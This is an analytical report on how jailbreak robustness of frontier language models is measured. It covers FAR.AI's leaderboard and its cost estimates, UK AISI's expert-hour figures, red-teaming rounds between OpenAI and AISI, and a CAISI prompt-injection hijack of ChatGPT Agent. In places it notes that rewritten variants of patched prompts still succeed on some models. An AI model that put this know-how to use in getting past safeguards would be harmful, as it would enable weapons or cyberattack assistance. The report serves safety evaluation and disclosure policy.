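The costs cover API charges, not the expert's time or the work of building the toolkit. FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), overstates the result by claiming that $58 was enough to find an attack that worked on Grok 4.5 in every domain. Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for that model in biology with either kind of search.

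A model with a zero in the table may still be vulnerable. FAR.AI left out adaptive attacks, which can work especially well on robust models, because they would have cost too much to run on so many requests. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) mention a universal jailbreak that got help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that withstood FAR.AI's test.

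The test may also have missed some universal jailbreaks because of its automated judges. Compared with human labels on 600 answers, the judges counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of real successes. At those rates, a jailbreak that works on 90% of requests would score about 69%, below the 75% threshold. In biology the judges missed a third of real successes, so even a jailbreak that always works might score only about 67%. That could partly explain the result for Grok 4.5 in biology, but it is unlikely to explain all of it, because ten expert attacks passed the threshold in biology on the older Grok 4.3.

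### How FAR.AI estimates the cost of a first jailbreak

The average in the table is FAR.AI's spending divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. But an attacker needs only one, and many of the 63 found on Grok 4.5 may be versions of the same idea. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimate what a careful attacker would spend to find the first. This attacker tries each attack on eight requests and continues only if at least half succeed. The attacker then brings the total to 103 attempts, enough to distinguish a true success rate of 85% from one of 75% with reasonable confidence. The expected cost is

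cost = c · [8 + s · (103 − 8)] · (N / W) · R.

Here c is the average price of one attempt, s is the average chance that an attack passes the first eight requests, N is the number of attacks in the pool, and W is the number expected to pass both stages. R equals 1 if the successful attacks share no techniques and rises as they become more alike. In an invented example, an attempt costs $0.05, s is 0.2, one attack in 20 passes both stages and R is 1.5. The attacker then makes 27 attempts per attack on average, and the expected cost is 0.05 · 27 · 20 · 1.5 = $40.50.

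In the four domains where random search succeeded, this method gives costs of $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI's headline claim that both models broke for under $300 therefore holds only for the plain average. The method also changes which domain looks weakest, though not the ranking of the models. Cyberattacks are Grok 4.5's cheapest domain in the launch post, at $24, but the most expensive of the four by this method, at $206, perhaps because many of the successful attacks were near-duplicates.

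If no attack succeeds, W is zero and the formula gives no finite cost. Timm and colleagues then set W to about 3, because zero successes among N independent attacks implies, with 95% confidence, that at most about 3 in N would work. This gives a lower bound of $14,200 on the cost. The bound is the same for Claude Fable 5 in every domain and for Grok 4.5 in biology, so it can't show which of them is harder to break. Testing twice as many attacks without a success would roughly double the bound, even if the models stayed the same.

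FAR.AI compared the plain average of $58 with this bound when it claimed that costs varied more than a hundredfold. If both figures are calculated with the formula, the gap between Grok 4.5 and the two strongest models is at least 69-fold to 139-fold, depending on the domain.

### Old attack families that still work

According to the launch post, every weakness FAR.AI found belongs to a known class of attack that already has a defense. This is largely because the test used techniques that were nearly all public already, so it could hardly have revealed an unknown class. The more important result is that Google and SpaceXAI had left their models open to techniques that Anthropic and OpenAI had learned to stop.

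Copying public prompts word for word would probably have revealed less. Timm and colleagues expected developers to have patched widely shared prompts, so they usually wrote new ones that used the same mechanism. The success of these new prompts against Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro is consistent with developers blocking known prompts but not variants of them.

The age of an attack family is therefore a poor guide to its value as a test. Developers can learn to block a family quickly, as Peng and colleagues showed, but only if they make the effort. Old techniques can be useless for finding weaknesses in Claude Fable 5 but still expose hundreds in Grok 4.5.

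Protection can also be limited to one topic. Expert attacks produced ten universal jailbreaks in biology against Grok 4.3 and none against Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, the number stayed about the same or rose, and random search found more overall. An evaluator who had kept only biology prompts would have reported a large improvement. In an interview with The Cognitive Revolution, *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, FAR.AI's chief executive Adam Gleave explains that developers began with biology, where harmful requests are easier to separate from legitimate ones. Chemistry is harder because much of the sensitive knowledge also has ordinary industrial uses.

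#### The minimal standard

FAR.AI turned the same 67 techniques into a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. A model meets the standard if no known or easily discovered jailbreak built from these techniques can reliably get usable help with weapons or cyberattacks. Timm and colleagues argue that developers can meet it with defenses that competitors already run and have described publicly, such as filters on inputs and outputs and monitors that read the model's reasoning before it answers. They don't claim that meeting the standard makes a model secure.

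Developers can train on the techniques in the standard, and FAR.AI wants them to. If they all do, every model will pass and the test will no longer distinguish between them, though users will be safer. FAR.AI plans to revise the standard as attacks and defenses change. It also held back some attacks from the first version, which could give later versions attacks that developers haven't prepared for.

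### What FAR.AI told the developers

Before publication, FAR.AI sent its unredacted report to frontier companies so they could correct errors and improve their safeguards. It also gave the affected companies full transcripts of successful attacks. The developers could have learned a great deal even without the transcripts, because FAR.AI had sent several hundred thousand prompts to models on hosted services.

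Timm and colleagues report no retest of a model after a fix. Their comparison of Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5 isn't one, because they tested the two models two weeks apart and both before the report came out. FAR.AI could easily draw another 1,000 combinations from the pool of 100 million and run them on a patched model. A low score would show that the patch covered more than the exact prompts FAR.AI used. But every combination would still come from the same 67 techniques, so the attacks FAR.AI held back would be a harder test.

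OpenAI may also have gained an advantage from its earlier work with FAR.AI. FAR.AI's post *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* describes how FAR.AI tested GPT-5 with OpenAI and helped improve the model's safeguards. If FAR.AI reused some of those techniques on GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI had a chance to learn them beforehand. This probably matters little for techniques that were already public, but it could matter for those FAR.AI developed itself.

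### Expert hours in government tests

By late 2025, UK AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards it had tested. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two unnamed leading models released six months apart. An expert needed ten minutes to jailbreak the earlier model for biological misuse requests and more than seven hours to jailbreak the later one.

The table adds two figures from *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by the institute's Xander Davies (2025), and two rough estimates from Gleave's interview.

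| Target | Type of request | Expert time to find a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier model, unnamed | Biological misuse | 10 minutes |
| Model released six months later, unnamed | Biological misuse | Over 7 hours |
| Unnamed model | Biological misuse | 5 hours |
| Unnamed model | Other harmful content | 10 minutes |
| Recent OpenAI and Anthropic models | Not specified | Weeks |
| Leading open-weight models | Not specified | A few hours at most |

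The rise from ten minutes to seven hours is good evidence of better safeguards, but its size depends heavily on one public attack. The expert broke the earlier model with a publicly known weakness and had to invent a new attack for the later one. If the earlier model's developer had blocked the public attack, the expert might have needed hours to break that model too.

The range of requests tested, within biology and beyond it, also matters. A developer could truthfully report that an expert needed five hours to break its model, even if other harmful requests took ten minutes. UK AISI says that some safeguards, such as additional monitoring models, may cover only one kind of request, and that topics with few legitimate uses may be easier to defend. Differences between AI systems usually depend on how much work the company puts into its defenses. UK AISI found almost no relationship between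 a model's general ability and its resistance to attack.

These hours also don't apply directly to outside attackers. UK AISI expects a novice to need far longer than its experts, and developers may give the institute information and access that criminals lack, which shortens the search.

### Finding, fixing and testing again

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes such a collaboration in detail. From May 2025, UK AISI attacked the safeguards meant to stop ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 from helping with biological weapons. OpenAI and UK AISI worked in repeated rounds and met roughly once a week.

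1. OpenAI gave the testers prototypes of its safeguards, its internal policies and access to the reasoning of its monitoring models. It also switched off some protections so that they could attack single components.
2. UK AISI looked for universal jailbreaks, both by hand and with automated tools.
3. It reported what it found, and OpenAI changed the product, its enforcement rules or the training of its classifiers.
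4. OpenAI set up a new configuration, and UK AISI attacked again.

The work had produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports by the time GPT-5 came out in August. VentureBeat reports that red teams found seven universal exploits in ChatGPT Agent and that OpenAI deployed fixes before launch.

OpenAI used a set of UK AISI's universal jailbreaks both to improve its monitors and to measure the improvement. A better score on that set shows only that the monitors could handle the reported attacks. UK AISI's later attempts are stronger evidence, because the testers could try something new after every fix. By the end, the testers could still find universal jailbreaks, but they needed sophisticated methods and triggered many moderation flags.

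OpenAI argues that a real attacker who triggered so many flags would probably lose their account. The testers didn't because OpenAI had disabled bans for them. Gleave is less confident in bans, since resellers sell cheap new accounts. How hard the jailbreak is for a real attacker therefore depends partly on how well OpenAI enforces its rules, which the expert hours don't measure.

The US centre, CAISI, worked with OpenAI on a different problem, the security of ChatGPT Agent. In July 2025 its experts found two software flaws that they at first thought nobody could exploit. They then combined the flaws with a prompt injection and took control of the agent's session in about half of their attempts. An attacker could have operated the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites the user was logged in to.

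CAISI reported the attack immediately, and OpenAI fixed the vulnerability within one business day. OpenAI doesn't say whether CAISI tried to get around the fix. Retesting is more important when the weakness is in the model or its classifiers than when it is in ordinary software, because a software repair may close a flaw completely, but training a model against one jailbreak can leave related jailbreaks working.

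### Why hours and dollars also age

Measuring the attacker's effort avoids the problem of leaked prompts, but the result depends on the attacker's skill and tools. In FAR.AI's tests of Grok 4.5, about one in 16 random attacks was universal, compared with three in four of the expert's attacks. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the proportions were about one in 56 and nearly one in two. Anyone who obtained the expert's combinations would have to try far fewer attacks, even though the models' safeguards would be no weaker.

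The number of hours experts need to break a model can fall for the same reason. Testers who have broken one of a developer's models know more about how that developer's safeguards work when they start on the next. Automated search can also take over work that people used to do. Gleave expects the best results when people find a persuasive approach and a search program makes it reliable. An unchanged model that took seven hours to break in 2025 might take much less time today.

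FAR.AI's estimate of the dollar cost for a model also depends on what the developer charges, so it halves if the developer halves the price of its API. Longer answers and more reasoning raise the estimate because each attempt uses more paid text.

As with automated attackers, a fair comparison of an old model and its successor requires the same attackers and tools for both. FAR.AI came close when it used the same kinds of search on Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5 two weeks apart. Human experts learn from whichever model they attack first, so half should start with the old model and half with the new one.

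### When to report a jailbreak

A jailbreak that UK AISI reports soon stops being useful as a fresh attack. The institute could keep the jailbreak secret and test the next model with it, but criminals might find it in the meantime. If a jailbreak gets a model to help with biological weapons, the possible harm is too great to justify waiting months for a better measurement.

Withholding only part of the evidence for a short time would be easier to defend. The evaluator could report the mechanism and a few examples immediately, keep some variants, and test the fix on those before handing them over. This would show whether the developer had blocked the whole family of attacks or only the reported examples. The developer would need to make the fix quickly, or withholding the variants would leave users exposed for longer.

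No common rule governs this timing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that developers listen to FAR.AI's reports but decide alone when to update their safeguards, and don't guarantee that they will. OpenAI and Anthropic pay outsiders for jailbreaks that elicit help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Participants sign confidentiality agreements with no fixed end, and Anthropic's covers even jailbreaks it has already fixed. But Anthropic's newer program for cyberattack jailbreaks lets participants publish once they have agreed on the timing with the company, and they may report the same jailbreak to other developers.

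Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a model from software security. An independent organisation would receive each jailbreak, notify all affected developers and governments at once, and allow publication after a limited embargo. Under older software norms, the embargo lasted a few months. The organisation would also publish how long each developer took to fix its models. This would mostly protect users and inform the public, but it would also shorten the useful life of private attacks, because each report would reach every affected developer instead of just one.

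Some jailbreaks keep working after they are disclosed because nobody acts on them. Barton-Cooper sent a universal jailbreak to xAI, now SpaceXAI, in October 2025 and received only an automated reply. Gleave describes reporting similar findings to two developers. One treated the problem as a top priority, and the other said it was not on its roadmap. If a developer does nothing, the reported jailbreak may remain an effective test of its models for years.

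### Access to models and the classified US process

The cycle of attacks and fixes can continue as long as testers keep finding new attacks and developers keep giving testers access. New attacks already take longer to find on the best-defended models. If finding a universal jailbreak takes weeks instead of minutes, the same team can complete far fewer rounds before a release. The longer search would be a sign that defenses had improved, but it would also make it harder to tell whether a model is robust or the testers had too little time to break it.

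Testers' access depends on the developers. OpenAI's agreements with both institutes are voluntary, and only the developer can provide an unreleased model or switch off part of its safeguards. In a 2026 hacking test, for example, UK AISI used a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without its cyber classifiers. FAR.AI showed that an outsider can run useful tests through an ordinary API, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that looking for harmful outputs violates developers' usage policies. A company that dislikes the results could close the accounts.

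Findings can also harm a developer. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that, days after the launch of Claude Fable 5, the US government shut down access to it because of an alleged cyber jailbreak. Such bans could make companies more reluctant to invite testers, but this one seems to have had the opposite effect, since Anthropic opened its program for cyber jailbreaks afterwards.

A new US process might make testing more regular. The Next Web's *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests built to measure them* (2026) reported in July that federal agencies had until 1 August to set up a classified procedure for benchmarking frontier models. The article describes the procedure as a way to grade models' cyber capabilities and doesn't mention safeguards. An agency can measure hacking skill on a model with its safeguards switched off, so the process doesn't have to include jailbreak tests. If it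 does include them and the agencies run them on a developer's servers, classification would keep the attacks from the public but not from the developer.
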